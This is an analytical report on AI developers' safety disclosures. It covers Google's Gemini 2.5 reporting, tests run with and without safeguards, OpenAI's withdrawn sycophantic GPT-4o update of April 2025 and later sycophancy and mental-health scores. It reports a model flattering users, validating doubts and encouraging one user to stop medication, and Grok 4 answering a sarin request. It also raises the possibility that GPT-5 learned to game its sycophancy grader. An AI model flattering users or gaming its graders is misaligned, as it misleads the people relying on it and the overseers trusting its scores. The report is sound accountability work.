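The critics have a stronger case on contents than on timing. The White House commitment includes reporting the results of adversarial testing, and Bankston found no details of these in the 16 April card. If that card was the promised report, it was incomplete, and Google did not publish anything close to a complete one until 28 April at the earliest.

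The parliamentarians' charge relied on the Seoul commitments and has two parts. Clause I requires companies to assess risks before deploying a model, and to consider outside evaluations "as appropriate". Google says it did its own assessment in time, and a late report does not prove otherwise. The phrase "as appropriate" leaves companies largely free to decide whether to use outside evaluators. PauseAI's *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, a background paper to the letter, therefore alleges only that Google broke the "spirit" of this clause.

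Clause VIII, the promise to explain how outsiders are involved, is a bigger problem for Google. Unlike clause VII, it has no exemption for commercially sensitive information. Google ignored journalists' questions on the subject in April, and its updated card then mentioned outside testers without naming them or referring to any government. PauseAI calls this an explicit violation. Google might answer that clause VIII also has no deadline and that it gave TIME the names in August. But by declining to answer a direct question about government testing, Google failed to explain how governments were involved. After others in the discussion pointed out this evidence, Stein-Perlman agreed that, on balance, Google had not fully complied with the Seoul commitments, though he questioned how much these particular commitments mattered.

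His comparison with other companies holds up reasonably well. Google took 22 days, about as long as OpenAI took for deep research (23), roughly half as long as xAI (42), and a quarter as long as OpenAI had taken for GPT-4o the year before (87). This doesn't excuse Google, but it helps explain why the campaigners' choice of target looked odd to him. Miller told TIME that PauseAI UK was worried about other companies too and had picked Google because it was nearby. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London.

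### How much the reports contained

In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, compared the safety documents of seven developers. It counted how many pages they gave to ordinary safety tests, tests for severe risks such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, and work by outside evaluators.

| Model | Total pages | Safety tests | Severe-risk tests | Outside evaluations |
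|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Opus (Anthropic) | 122 | 10.5 | 36 | 2 |
| o3 and o4-mini (OpenAI) | 31.5 | 7 | 16 | 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 17 | 2 | 8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 14.5 | 2 | 1 | None listed |
| Grok 3 (xAI) | No card found | – | – | – |

The other two developers were Chinese. DeepSeek's 22-page report on its R1 model had nothing on safety tests, and Zhipu's 12.5-page report on GLM-4 had one page on them.

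Total length is a crude measure. Anthropic's figure covers two models and includes 29 pages on alignment, which cover deception, hidden goals and sycophancy. Google's figure counts the card of 28 April but not the longer report of late June. Google gave 47% of its pages to severe risks and OpenAI 51%, so the two were closer in emphasis than in length. The institute judged Google's card more detailed than OpenAI's on cyberattacks, even though it was shorter.

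In its single page on severe risks, Meta says it tested whether Llama 4 could automate cyberattacks and had experts probe it for help with chemical and biological weapons, but it gives no figures for either. A card like this can appear on release day and still omit the results readers need to judge the model.

### Results with and without safeguards

Even a long, prompt report can be incomplete if it covers only one of the two conditions in which developers can test a model for dangerous abilities. In one, they remove the safeguards so that the model tries to answer everything, which shows what somebody could do with it after getting round the safeguards. In the other, they test the model as customers will use it, with its training to refuse and any filters in place, to see how well the safeguards work.

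Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, argue that companies should publish both. The team, from the research non-profit FAR.AI, sets out four possible combinations:

- **Few dangerous abilities, reliable refusals.** The model poses little risk, even if somebody breaks its safeguards.
- **Few dangerous abilities, unreliable refusals.** The company can probably release the model, but needs better safeguards before it builds a more capable one.
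- **Dangerous abilities, reliable refusals.** The company may be able to offer the model through a service that it controls, but should not let people download or freely retrain it.
- **Dangerous abilities, unreliable refusals.** The company should strengthen the safeguards before any release.

A reader who sees results only from tests with safeguards, or only from tests without them, cannot tell both what a model is capable of and how well its safeguards work. A model that refuses every request for help with a chemical weapon might be unable to give useful help, or it might give detailed help to someone who finds a prompt that gets past its safeguards. A high score on a weapons test taken without safeguards doesn't show how much help an ordinary customer could get from the model.

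The researchers found that companies rarely published test results both with and without safeguards. Of the leading models in their survey, OpenAI's o1 had the fullest report, with detailed results for each condition. Anthropic tested Claude 3 and 3.5 for weapons knowledge in a "low-refusal" version, but did not define the term or give results for the version on sale. Google's figures for Gemini 1.5 came only from the version with safeguards, although its cloud customers could remove those safeguards by retraining the model on data they chose. Meta wrote one sentence about Llama 3.1's potential to help with weapons and did not specify which version it had tested. Newer models had mostly replaced these by mid-2025, so the survey describes earlier practice.

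The team also ran a small experiment to show how the two kinds of result work together. The researchers had no access to versions without safeguards, so they used chemistry questions harmless enough that the models would answer them. GPT-4o and o1 got 70–75% right, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 55% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 45%. When the researchers rewrote the questions as requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make, GPT-4o complied with about half of them and each of the other three with fewer than 15%. GPT-4o and o1 look equally worrying on the chemistry questions alone, but GPT-4o complied with the dangerous requests far more often. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen and colleagues, 2025) stresses that its cut-offs for a "dangerous" score were arbitrary and that the exercise was not a formal safety evaluation.

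xAI's card for Grok 4, for all its lateness, does report both kinds of test. With safeguards removed, the version for software developers scored 60% on a test of practical virology on which human experts average 22.1%. With them in place, it answered almost none of the harmful requests in xAI's own collection, even when the tester used tricks to get round its refusals. Grok 4 therefore belongs with the models that have dangerous abilities and reliable refusals, provided that xAI's test of the refusals was realistic.

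An AI Lab Watch post reports that about a week after xAI published its model card for Grok 4, the model still complied with a plain request for instructions for making the nerve agent sarin, and began to refuse only later. The card does not mention any attempt by people to break the model's safeguards as a determined user would. For deception, political bias and sycophancy, xAI writes that its system prompt improved the model's behaviour, but it gives only the scores with the prompt, so readers cannot tell how much the prompt helped.

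## April and May 2025: a ChatGPT update released without a sycophancy test

OpenAI wrote its main safety reports for new models and seldom wrote them for changes to existing ones. In April 2025 it changed the personality of GPT-4o, which had been in ChatGPT for almost a year, and the model became so flattering that the company withdrew the update within days. OpenAI had not tested the update for sycophancy. It explained the failure in some detail and made promises, some of which outsiders can check.

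### From rollout to rollback

OpenAI gave most of the dates in its account of 2 May:

- **Thursday 24 April.** OpenAI began sending the update to ChatGPT users.
- **Friday 25 April.** It completed the rollout. Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote on X that the company had "improved both intelligence and personality".
- **Saturday 26 and Sunday 27 April.** Staff watched early use and read feedback. By Sunday they could see that the model was misbehaving, and late that night they changed its system prompt to limit the damage.
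- **Monday 28 April.** OpenAI started to restore the previous version. This took about 24 hours, because the company wanted to keep the service stable.
- **Tuesday 29 April.** Altman said that all free users had the old version back and that paying users would "hopefully" have it that day, as Peters reported for The Verge. OpenAI published its first explanation.
- **Friday 2 May.** OpenAI published the longer account.

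OpenAI wrote that, besides flattering users, the model had validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. One Reddit user said that ChatGPT had supported their decision to stop taking a medicine, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026). About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, but OpenAI did not estimate how many of them had talked to the flattering version.

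Altman announced the update, and so did OpenAI in *Model Release Notes*, its running list of changes. The company nevertheless wrote later that it "didn't proactively announce" the update because it expected the change to be subtle. The entry in the notes listed better timing in saving memories, better problem-solving in science and mathematics, and "subtle changes" that made the model more proactive, but gave no warning of sycophancy. Neowin (2025) noted that OpenAI shared no new benchmark scores because the improvements were hard to quantify.

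OpenAI had made a similar excuse in August 2024, when it announced a GPT-4o update that users "tend to prefer". It admitted that it could not say exactly how the answers differed, because measuring and describing such changes was still a research problem. OpenAI had therefore been choosing updates partly by their popularity for at least eight months before the sycophantic update of April 2025.

Neither of OpenAI's two explanations includes a sycophancy score for the withdrawn update or the version that replaced it. Users had to take the company's word that the older version was "more balanced". GPT-4o stayed in ChatGPT until 13 February 2026. By October 2026, people had filed at least 13 lawsuits against OpenAI over harm they blamed on the model, according to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*. That count covers GPT-4o as a whole, so it is weak evidence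 about four days in April, and the allegations do not prove that the chatbot caused the harm.

### OpenAI's account of the cause

In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to "short-term feedback", meaning how users react to a single answer rather than how they feel about the chatbot over time. The company gave a more specific explanation on 2 May.

OpenAI trains each update with several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and decides how much weight to give each one. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, changed the use of memory, and included fresher training data. OpenAI had found each change beneficial on its own, but believed that together they weakened the main reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check".

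A small calculation with invented numbers shows how changes that look harmless separately can do this. Suppose a user asks about a weak business plan. The main signal gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.4, while the approval signal gives them 0.3 and 0.9. If approval has weight *w* and the main signal has the rest, the honest answer leads by

0.4 × (1 − *w*) − 0.6 × *w* = 0.4 − *w*.

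With no weight on approval, the honest answer scores 0.4 higher than the flattering one. A change that shifts a quarter of the weight to approval reduces the difference to 0.15, so a tester who tries that change alone still sees the honest answer score higher. Two such changes together raise *w* to 0.5. The flattering answer then scores 0.1 higher, and training pushes the model towards flattery.

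Only one of the changes OpenAI named in the update was a new reward signal. Memory and fresher data would have affected the model in other ways. OpenAI said it had seen cases where stored facts about a user made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence of a broad effect.

OpenAI called this explanation an "early assessment". The company could have tested it by retraining the model without the thumbs signal, then without the memory change, and comparing the results, but it reported no such experiment. The explanation is still plausible, because training on approval is known to make models sycophantic and the timing fits.

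### What the review showed

Before the release, OpenAI put the update through its usual checks.

| Stage | What OpenAI looked at | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | "Generally looked good" |
| Expert spot checks | How the model came across in conversation | Some testers felt that its behaviour was "slightly off" |
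| Safety evaluations | Mainly harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | No separate result given; no test for sycophancy |
| Small A/B test | Thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use | The users who tried it seemed to like it |

The A/B test was the least suited to detecting the fault. OpenAI had trained the model partly on thumbs-up ratings and then used the same kind of ratings as part of the test. If users reward flattery, a flattering model should do well on such a test, so the good result was not independent evidence that the update was sound.

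The safety evaluations had a different gap, because most of them dealt with malicious users, whereas a sycophantic model harms people who ask in good faith by telling them they are right. OpenAI had some tests for other kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception and hallucination (stating falsehoods as fact), but it used them mostly to track progress over time, not to stop a launch. Even if it had had a sycophancy test in April, it might have recorded a bad score and released the update anyway.

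The staff experts came closest to finding the problem, although none of them explicitly reported sycophancy. Some were more worried about the change in tone and style, which in hindsight was probably the same problem. OpenAI released the update despite a few people's unease because two sets of numbers were favourable, chiefly the A/B users' responses. It later conceded that this was "the wrong call".

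OpenAI knew sycophancy was a risk, so the missing test is hard to excuse as an oversight. Staff had discussed sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while", and the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged it. The company had researchers working on emotional reliance and on mirroring, a model's habit of copying the user's mood or manner, but had not made their work part of the release process. Sharma and colleagues had published their test data eighteen months earlier. Those tests might have missed some of the flattery, but they would at least have given OpenAI a measure of sycophancy to weigh against the A/B test results.

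### The promises of 2 May

OpenAI made four commitments on 2 May that bear on later releases:

1. It would integrate sycophancy evaluations into its deployment process.
2. It would treat behaviour problems, including hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality, as grounds to block a launch, even when the evidence was qualitative and the A/B results looked good.
3. It would announce updates to ChatGPT's models "whether 'subtle' or not".
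4. When it announced an incremental update, it would include an explanation of known limitations, as it did for major launches.

OpenAI also planned to give more weight to spot checks, improve its offline and A/B tests, and in some cases let volunteers try a model before launch.

None of these commits OpenAI to publishing sycophancy scores, before a release or at any other time. The first is only a promise to test. OpenAI began publishing sycophancy scores with GPT-5 in August 2025, which went further than anything it had promised in May.

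The second promise is potentially the most valuable and the hardest to verify. If OpenAI holds back an update because the model flatters people, the public will normally never hear of it. Outsiders can see only the flattering models that OpenAI releases, and to judge whether a release broke the promise, they need to know whether staff had noticed the problem beforehand. OpenAI also set no threshold. Outsiders could have checked a rule that a model must not score worse than its predecessor on a named test, once the company published the scores. The phrase "proxy measurements or qualitative signals" instead leaves the decision to the company's judgment. That may be sensible while sycophancy is so hard to measure, but it means that no release could clearly break the promise.

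The fourth promise, to list an update's known limitations when announcing it, comes closest to a promise to publish test results. If a test showed that an update had made ChatGPT more sycophantic, an honest list would have to say so, and users would know from the first day. But OpenAI could keep the promise by describing the problem in a sentence, without giving a score, and the promise would not require it to report a good result.

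### The Safety Evaluations Hub

Twelve days later, on 14 May, OpenAI opened its Safety Evaluations Hub, which seemed to meet much of the need that the GPT-4o affair had exposed. OpenAI's *Safety evaluations hub* (2025) said the page would let the company share results "on an ongoing basis" and was part of an effort to communicate "more proactively about safety".

The hub covered four kinds of test:

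- **Disallowed content.** OpenAI checked whether a model refused harmful requests, and also whether it answered harmless ones.
- **Jailbreaks.** These are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training. OpenAI used a set from academic research and another that human testers had written.
- **Hallucinations.** Models answered factual questions without access to the web. One set had about four thousand short questions, and another asked about people.
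- **Instruction hierarchy.** OpenAI gave a model conflicting instructions and checked whether it followed the source with higher authority, for example the developer over the user.

The hub's tests did not include one for sycophancy. The hallucination tests come closest, but they measure whether a model knows a fact, and a model can know a fact and still abandon it when a user objects. Less than two weeks earlier, OpenAI had promised to build sycophancy tests into its releases, so it may not have had one ready. Because the hub held only some of OpenAI's tests, the company could choose whether and when to add one for sycophancy.

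OpenAI did use the hub to publish detailed safety results for GPT-4.1, a model for which it had declined to write a safety report. It posted them on 14 May, the day the model reached paying ChatGPT users and about a month after developers had first used it.

OpenAI committed only to updating the hub "periodically", though Wiggers (2025), in *OpenAI pledges to publish AI safety test results more often*, reported that it intended to do so with "major model updates". If so, OpenAI should have updated the hub when it released GPT-5 in August 2025. In February 2026, however, an unofficial mirror of the hub still gave 14 May 2025 as the date of the last update and listed the same four tests. The mirror may have been out of date, so this does not prove that OpenAI failed to update the original, but there is no good evidence that the hub was updated regularly or ever covered sycophancy.

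Records from ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to companies' web pages, show that OpenAI's main safety page linked to a "deployment safety hub" in June and August 2026. In late November, that newer site, OpenAI's *Deployment safety*, listed system cards and their addenda but did not mention the Safety Evaluations Hub. OpenAI seems to have replaced the old hub without announcing it, and it is unclear whether the company still maintained the old hub in December 2026.

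The old hub let readers choose a test and compare several models on it, which is awkward to do across separate documents. But the newer site has dated addenda for particular ChatGPT updates, which are much better evidence of what OpenAI published and when.

### Later updates and their known limitations

Release notes are the natural place to check the third and fourth promises. The table covers changes to existing ChatGPT models and features that OpenAI listed in its model release notes after 2 May 2025. It leaves out new models and retirements.

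| Update | What OpenAI announced | Limitations given in the note |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 12 May 2025 | More reliable use of the image tool | None |
| o4-mini, early June 2025 | Nothing until it withdrew the update on 6 June | None |
| Advanced Voice, 7 June 2025 | More natural speech, and translation | Uneven audio; stray sounds resembling adverts, gibberish or music |
| GPT-5 Instant, 3 October 2025 | Better support for people in distress | None |
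| GPT-5.2 thinking time, 10 January 2026 | Nothing until 4 February | An accidental cut, explained afterwards |
| GPT-5.2 personality, 22 January 2026 | A more conversational tone | None |
| GPT-5.2 Instant, 10 February 2026 | A more measured tone and clearer advice | None |
| GPT-5.3 Instant, 16 March 2026 | Fewer teasing phrases at the end of answers | None |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, 28 May 2026 | Easier reading and more natural conversation | Loss of canvas, a writing and coding tool |
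| GPT-6 for free users, 29 October 2026 | Shorter and less flattering answers | None |

OpenAI has mostly kept its promise to announce small changes. It even announced a March 2026 update that stopped the model from ending its answers with lines like "You'll never believe…". There are two exceptions. In June 2025, barely a month after the promise, OpenAI withdrew a version of o4-mini that it had deployed less than a week earlier, because automated monitoring had detected more answers with flagged content. The release notes have no entry for that version's launch. In January 2026, the company shortened GPT-5.2's thinking time because users preferred faster replies. By mistake, it also cut thinking time in the "Extended" setting, which people choose for more careful reasoning. It disclosed both cuts 25 days later, when it corrected the mistake.

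OpenAI has done much worse at keeping its promise on known limitations. Of the updates in the table, only the voice update came with a list of them. OpenAI also listed limitations for o3-pro, a new model released three days after the voice update, but these were missing features such as image generation. No model release note after June 2025 has such a section. Several of the later updates changed the model's tone, as the April update had, so users most needed to know about the side effects of those updates.

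OpenAI promised to include the limitations when announcing an update, "so users can understand the good and the bad". It could answer that it explains them in other places. It keeps separate release notes for ChatGPT as a product, and it sometimes publishes a system card or an addendum for an update. These now come out sooner after the update. OpenAI released the GPT-5 update for people in distress on 3 October 2025 and published the addendum with its test results 24 days later, on 27 October. For a ChatGPT update on 6 August 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) came out the same day. The answer is partly convincing, but few people who use a free chatbot will look for an addendum to a system card.

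The update of 29 October 2026 is a good test of that defence because OpenAI knew of drawbacks and published them that day. It changed GPT-6 Luna, which OpenAI had brought to free users three weeks earlier. The release note, preserved in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, says the update will make answers more concise and "reduce overly flattering language", and explains who will receive it, but mentions no drawbacks.

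The addendum has several. According to Infobae, the new version made more factual errors than the old one on all six of OpenAI's measures, though fewer than the model that free users had in August. OpenAI showed the error rates in a chart without giving the figures in the text. It did give figures for health questions, where the new version scored lower on every test:

| Test | 7 October version | 29 October version |
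|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, adjusted for length | 50.4 | 48.2 |
| HealthBench Hard | 27.2 | 22.8 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 95.0 | 93.3 |
| HealthBench Professional | 48.2 | 47.4 |
| MentalHealthBench | 51.73 | 48.68 |

Some of these drops are small, but the 3.05-point fall on MentalHealthBench is probably real. The new score has a standard error of about 0.97, and if the old score was equally uncertain, the difference is a little over twice its standard error. The cause is less clear, because answers to the health questions also became about 12% shorter. The model may have lost points by leaving things out rather than because flattery was removed.

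Users also could not tell how much flattery the update had removed. Mixed, a website about AI, pointed out that OpenAI's note had no example conversations and no comparative results on flattery. OpenAI announced the update as less sycophantic eighteen months after withdrawing an earlier one for being sycophantic, but it gave free users no score to support the claim and did not warn them about the extra errors.

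## August 2025 to 2026: the sycophancy results OpenAI has published

OpenAI published its first sycophancy scores for a new model on 7 August 2025, in the system card for GPT-5. GPT-5 did much better than GPT-4o, but OpenAI gave too little detail for anyone outside the company to check the result. Its cards from April to September 2026 instead reported tests of mental health and emotional reliance, which only partly overlap with sycophancy.

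### The GPT-5 test

GPT-5 was a group of models behind a router, which sent each question either to a fast model or to a slower one that reasoned before answering. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) calls the fast model gpt-5-main and the slower one gpt-5-thinking. Gpt-5-main succeeded GPT-4o, so the card compares the two.

In May 2025 OpenAI promised to build sycophancy tests into its release process. For GPT-5 it also trained the models against sycophancy. It scored how sycophantic their answers were in conversations that resembled real ones, and used the scores as a reward signal. OpenAI expected this training to work better than a new system prompt, its first remedy for the April update.

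The company then measured sycophancy offline and online. Offline, it gave the models a fixed set of messages that resembled ChatGPT traffic and might provoke a bad answer. Online, it compared gpt-5-main with the latest GPT-4o using a random sample of answers to real users in early A/B tests.

| Model | Offline score (lower is better) | Offline change from GPT-4o | Online change from GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
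| GPT-4o, latest version | 0.145 | – | – |
| gpt-5-main | 0.052 | −64% | −69% for free users, −75% for paid users |
| gpt-5-thinking | 0.040 | −72% | Not reported |

OpenAI gave the offline scores and the online changes. The offline changes follow from the scores. For gpt-5-main:

(0.145 − 0.052) ÷ 0.145 ≈ 0.64, or about 64%.

### Why the offline and online falls differ

Sycophancy fell somewhat more in the online measurements than in the offline one. The two kinds of measurement cover different conversations, so this difference doesn't indicate an error. OpenAI chose the offline messages partly because they were likely to provoke flattery, while the online sample includes whatever people asked.

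The mix of conversations in a test can change the measured drop in sycophancy even when the models being compared stay the same. Suppose, hypothetically, that an old model flatters users in 20% of requests for feedback on their writing and in 10% of personal conversations, while a new one does so in 4% and 6%. On a test set split evenly between the two kinds of conversation, the rate falls from 15% to 5%, a drop of 67%. If real traffic is four-fifths requests for feedback and one-fifth personal conversations, the rate there falls from 18% to 4.4%, a drop of 76%.

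The two measurements may also have different units. The online figure is the change in "prevalence", the share of answers that count as sycophantic. OpenAI did not define the offline score, so 0.145 could mean that 14.5% of GPT-4o's answers were sycophantic, or it could be an average severity score. A model that flattered people just as often, but less strongly, would improve on average severity but not on prevalence.

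Chance may also explain part of the gap, including the difference between free and paid users. OpenAI called the online results preliminary and gave no margin of error for them.

### What outsiders cannot check

OpenAI did not publish a starting rate for sycophancy in real traffic, so a 69% drop means little on its own. It could be a fall from 10% of answers to 3.1%, or from 0.1% to 0.031%. With hundreds of millions of users, either reduction would be worth having, but the remaining sycophancy would be 100 times more common in the first case.

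OpenAI also did not publish the test messages, how many there were, the criteria for a sycophantic answer, or whether people or a model grader applied those criteria. Readers therefore cannot tell whether the test covered flattery in long emotional conversations or only the simpler case of a model accepting a user's wrong answer. They also cannot tell whether it penalised a model for agreeing with users who were right.

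OpenAI has good reasons to keep the test messages private, since they resemble real conversations and later models could more easily memorize a published test. But it disclosed more about its factuality tests in the same card. It printed the grader's full instructions for one set of tests and, for another, reported that human checkers agreed with the grader 75% of the time. It could have done both for sycophancy without releasing any user's messages.

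The grader matters more than usual here because OpenAI used a sycophancy score to train GPT-5. If the same grader produced the test results, GPT-5 may have learned to score well with that grader in particular, and its scores would overstate the improvement. Measuring sycophancy in real traffic is only a partial safeguard, since OpenAI may have used the same grader there.

The GPT-5 results have two other gaps. OpenAI compared GPT-5 with the latest GPT-4o, not with the version it had withdrawn in April, which still has no public sycophancy score. ChatGPT also switched users to a smaller "mini" model when they reached their usage limit. An appendix to the card has several safety tests for the mini models, but none for sycophancy.

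### The October addendum

OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that it still lacked good tests for emotional dependence and mental distress. Conversations involving either were important but apparently rare, which made them hard to measure. OpenAI promised to share more soon, and did so in its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), subtitled "Sensitive Conversations".

The addendum covers an update that OpenAI made to ChatGPT's default model with advice from more than 170 mental health experts. OpenAI published the results on 27 October 2025, 24 days after the update.

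OpenAI introduced two tests. The emotional reliance test checks whether the model encourages an unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT. The mental health test uses conversations in which the user shows signs of delusions, psychosis or mania. In both, a model grader checks whether each answer breaks OpenAI's policies, and the score is the share that do not.

| Test | Version of 15 August | Version of 3 October | Fall in failing answers |
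|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance | 0.507 | 0.976 | 95% |
| Mental health | 0.273 | 0.926 | 90% |
| Self-harm: intent | 0.874 | 0.933 | 47% |
| Self-harm: instructions | 0.805 | 0.890 | 44% |

The first two improvements are large and unlikely to be due to chance. A news report, *OpenAI data suggests 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly*, puts the number of conversations in the mental health test at over 1,000. But OpenAI built both new tests around cases that its existing models handled badly. A new model that was no better overall should still be expected to score higher on these tests, because its weaknesses would be in different places. This probably explains some of the gain. OpenAI also warned that the error rates do not represent ordinary use.

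OpenAI said the update reduced unsatisfactory responses by 65–80%. None of the reductions in the table is in that range, so the claim probably rests on other measurements. Some of the press also misreported it. TechBriefly's *OpenAI reveals over 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly* (2025) said the new version gave desirable responses about 65% more often. If a model already responds well 90% of the time, cutting its failures by 65% raises that figure to 96.5%, which makes good responses only about 7% more common.

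The same article reports that the new model complied with OpenAI's standards in 91% of test conversations about suicide, up from 77%. Neither self-harm test in the addendum has those scores. OpenAI had therefore released at least two sets of results on closely related behaviour within a few days, and readers of the press coverage would have had trouble matching them.

The addendum reports that the model's error rate on a test of short factual questions rose slightly, from 0.49 to 0.52. The release note for the update left this out.

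It has no sycophancy score. OpenAI compared the October version with one dated 15 August, eight days after the GPT-5 card, so ChatGPT's default model had apparently changed at least twice since the card came out. The score of 0.052 was for a version that most users no longer had. An update meant to make a chatbot more supportive could also easily make it more flattering, so OpenAI had good reason to run the sycophancy test again and publish the result.

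### Georgetown's criticism

Three former federal officials with experience of consumer protection criticised OpenAI's approach in an article that Georgetown Law (2025) published on 3 November. They were responding to the blog post that accompanied the addendum, and made four main complaints:

- OpenAI had not explained why it measured problems such as psychosis and self-harm but not others, such as substance abuse.
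- It had not described in detail how it identified problematic conversations.
- It had not committed to regular updates, and had warned that future measurements "may not be directly comparable to past ones".
- It was unclear how independent its clinical advisers were, or whether they could influence the company when their advice threatened revenue.

The officials' first complaint is the weakest as they worded it, because OpenAI had to start somewhere, and psychosis and suicide are obvious priorities. The complaint would have been strong if it had been about sycophancy, the subject of their article, which OpenAI had measured in August but left out in October.

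OpenAI has since published updates more regularly than the officials feared. Each 2026 card discussed below includes both new tests. But the officials' worry about comparability proved justified within a year.

Georgetown Law also listed remedies, one of which was a public commitment to release safety test results, including sycophancy evaluations, before rollouts. The attorneys general asked for almost the same commitment the following month.

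### The cards for later models

OpenAI's next flagship cards had much more on cyberattacks, biology and the behaviour of agents. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) came out on 23 April, and the *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), for the faster version that most ChatGPT users had, came out on 4 May. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) followed on 9 July. In August, OpenAI published a separate card, *GPT-5.6* (2026), for new versions of that model in ChatGPT. The card for GPT-6 Astra appeared in September.

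| Model | Date of card | Test named sycophancy | Mental health and emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | Yes, offline and online | No scores |
| GPT-5, October update | 27 October 2025 | No | Both, for the first time |
| GPT-5.1 | Scores from 2026 cards | None in those comparisons | Both |
| GPT-5.2 | Scores from 2026 cards | None in those comparisons | Both |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | Scores from 2026 cards | None in those comparisons | Both |
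| GPT-5.4 Thinking | Scores from 2026 cards | None in those comparisons | Both |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April 2026 | None in the contents list | Both |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 4 May 2026 | None anywhere in the card | Both |
| GPT-5.6 | 9 July 2026 | None in the contents list | Both |
| GPT-5.6, August versions | 6 August 2026 | None in the contents list | Both, with a separate emotional reliance test for under-18s |
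| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | None in the safety, health or alignment sections | Both |

The rows for GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 come from comparisons in later models' cards, which do not rule out a sycophancy score in one of those four models' own launch cards. If there was one, OpenAI did not repeat it in the later cards, although it did repeat the scores for emotional reliance.

OpenAI's promise of May 2025 did not cover publication, so the missing test doesn't break it, and OpenAI may still test for sycophancy before every release. But OpenAI usually explains why it has stopped reporting a test. In the Astra card, for example, it retired two tests of hidden malicious instructions because recent models did almost perfectly on them. The GPT-5.5 Instant card contains no such explanation for sycophancy, and a score of 0.052 had left room for improvement. OpenAI wrote in August 2025 that it planned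 to keep working on the problem.

### What the related tests measure

By April 2026 OpenAI had made its tests of mental health and emotional reliance harder. It replaced fixed conversations with "dynamic" ones, in which a simulated user responds to the model's answers. The simulated user is realistic but adversarial, and tries to draw the model into bad answers over a long exchange. A grader judges every message from the model, whereas the older tests covered only the last one. These changes suit the subject well, since people tend to become dependent on a chatbot, or have a delusion confirmed by one, over many messages.

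A sycophantic model could fail either test. It should fail the mental health test if it agrees with a user who believes the television is sending him messages, and the emotional reliance test if it tells a lonely user that nobody else understands her.

But most flattery is more ordinary. The man with the blood-pressure tablets has no delusions and no particular attachment to the chatbot, so a model that encourages him to stop taking them could pass both tests. So could a model that praises every business plan it reads. The new tests therefore cover some of the most dangerous results of sycophancy, but not the everyday flattery that made the April update notorious.

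### Scores that changed between cards

It is difficult to track even the two kinds of harm that the dynamic tests should let readers follow from model to model, as a comparison of the April and July cards for OpenAI's reasoning models shows.

| Model | Mental health, April card | Mental health, July card | Emotional reliance, April card | Emotional reliance, July card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 0.753 | 0.753 | 0.857 | 0.857 |
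| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.975 | 0.975 | 0.953 | 0.953 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.985 | 0.985 | 0.985 | 0.985 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.981 | 0.820 | 0.981 | 0.915 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 0.991 | – | 0.953 |

GPT-5.5's mental health score dropped from 0.981 to 0.820 in eleven weeks, so its failures rose from 1.9% of messages to 18%. The older models' scores did not change.

The July figure may come from a later version of GPT-5.5. If so, the model became much worse after its release at talking to people with signs of psychosis or mania, and OpenAI disclosed this only through a baseline score in another model's card. Or OpenAI may have changed the test or the grader and retested GPT-5.5 but not the older models. In that case, the older models' scores do not belong in the same table as GPT-5.5's.

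Whether GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the GPT-5.6 models, improved on emotional reliance depends on the baseline. It scored 0.953, which is better than GPT-5.5's 0.915 in July but worse than GPT-5.5's 0.981 in April. OpenAI says readers should generally not compare its latest results with scores outside the table, because its policies, graders and data change over time. This advice is sensible, but it leaves the public without a long-term record, as the former officials had predicted.

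### When a sevenfold rise is "not statistically significant"

GPT-5.5 Instant scored 0.963 on emotional reliance in its May 2026 card, down from 0.995 for its predecessor, GPT-5.3 Instant. The score is the share of messages that pass, so the share that fail rose from 0.5% to 3.7%, or about sevenfold. OpenAI wrote that the regression was "not statistically significant".

Both statements can be true if the test was small. OpenAI did not publish its size, but a rough calculation gives an upper limit. Assume that each model produced *n* independent messages and that OpenAI used the customary 5% threshold. The difference between the failure rates then counts as significant if it is more than 1.96 times its standard error, which is

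√[(0.005 × 0.995 + 0.037 × 0.963) ÷ *n*] = √(0.0406 ÷ *n*).

The difference is 0.032. For it to fall short of significance,

*n* < 1.96² × 0.0406 ÷ 0.032² ≈ 152.

So the test had the statistical power of at most about 150 independent messages per model. With 150 messages, OpenAI would have expected roughly one failure from the old model and five or six from the new one. The 95% margin of error on the difference would have been about 3.2 percentage points, so the result would have been compatible with no change in the failure rate or with a rise of more than six points.

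This estimate is rough for several reasons:

- **Messages in a conversation are not independent.** A model that starts encouraging dependence will probably continue, so its failures cluster. A test with 1,500 messages might carry no more information than 150 independent ones. The limit applies to this effective number, not to the number of messages OpenAI collected.
- **The normal approximation works poorly with so few failures.** An exact test is stricter. It would not find a significant difference even between one failure in 200 messages and seven in 200, so the true limit may be above 150.
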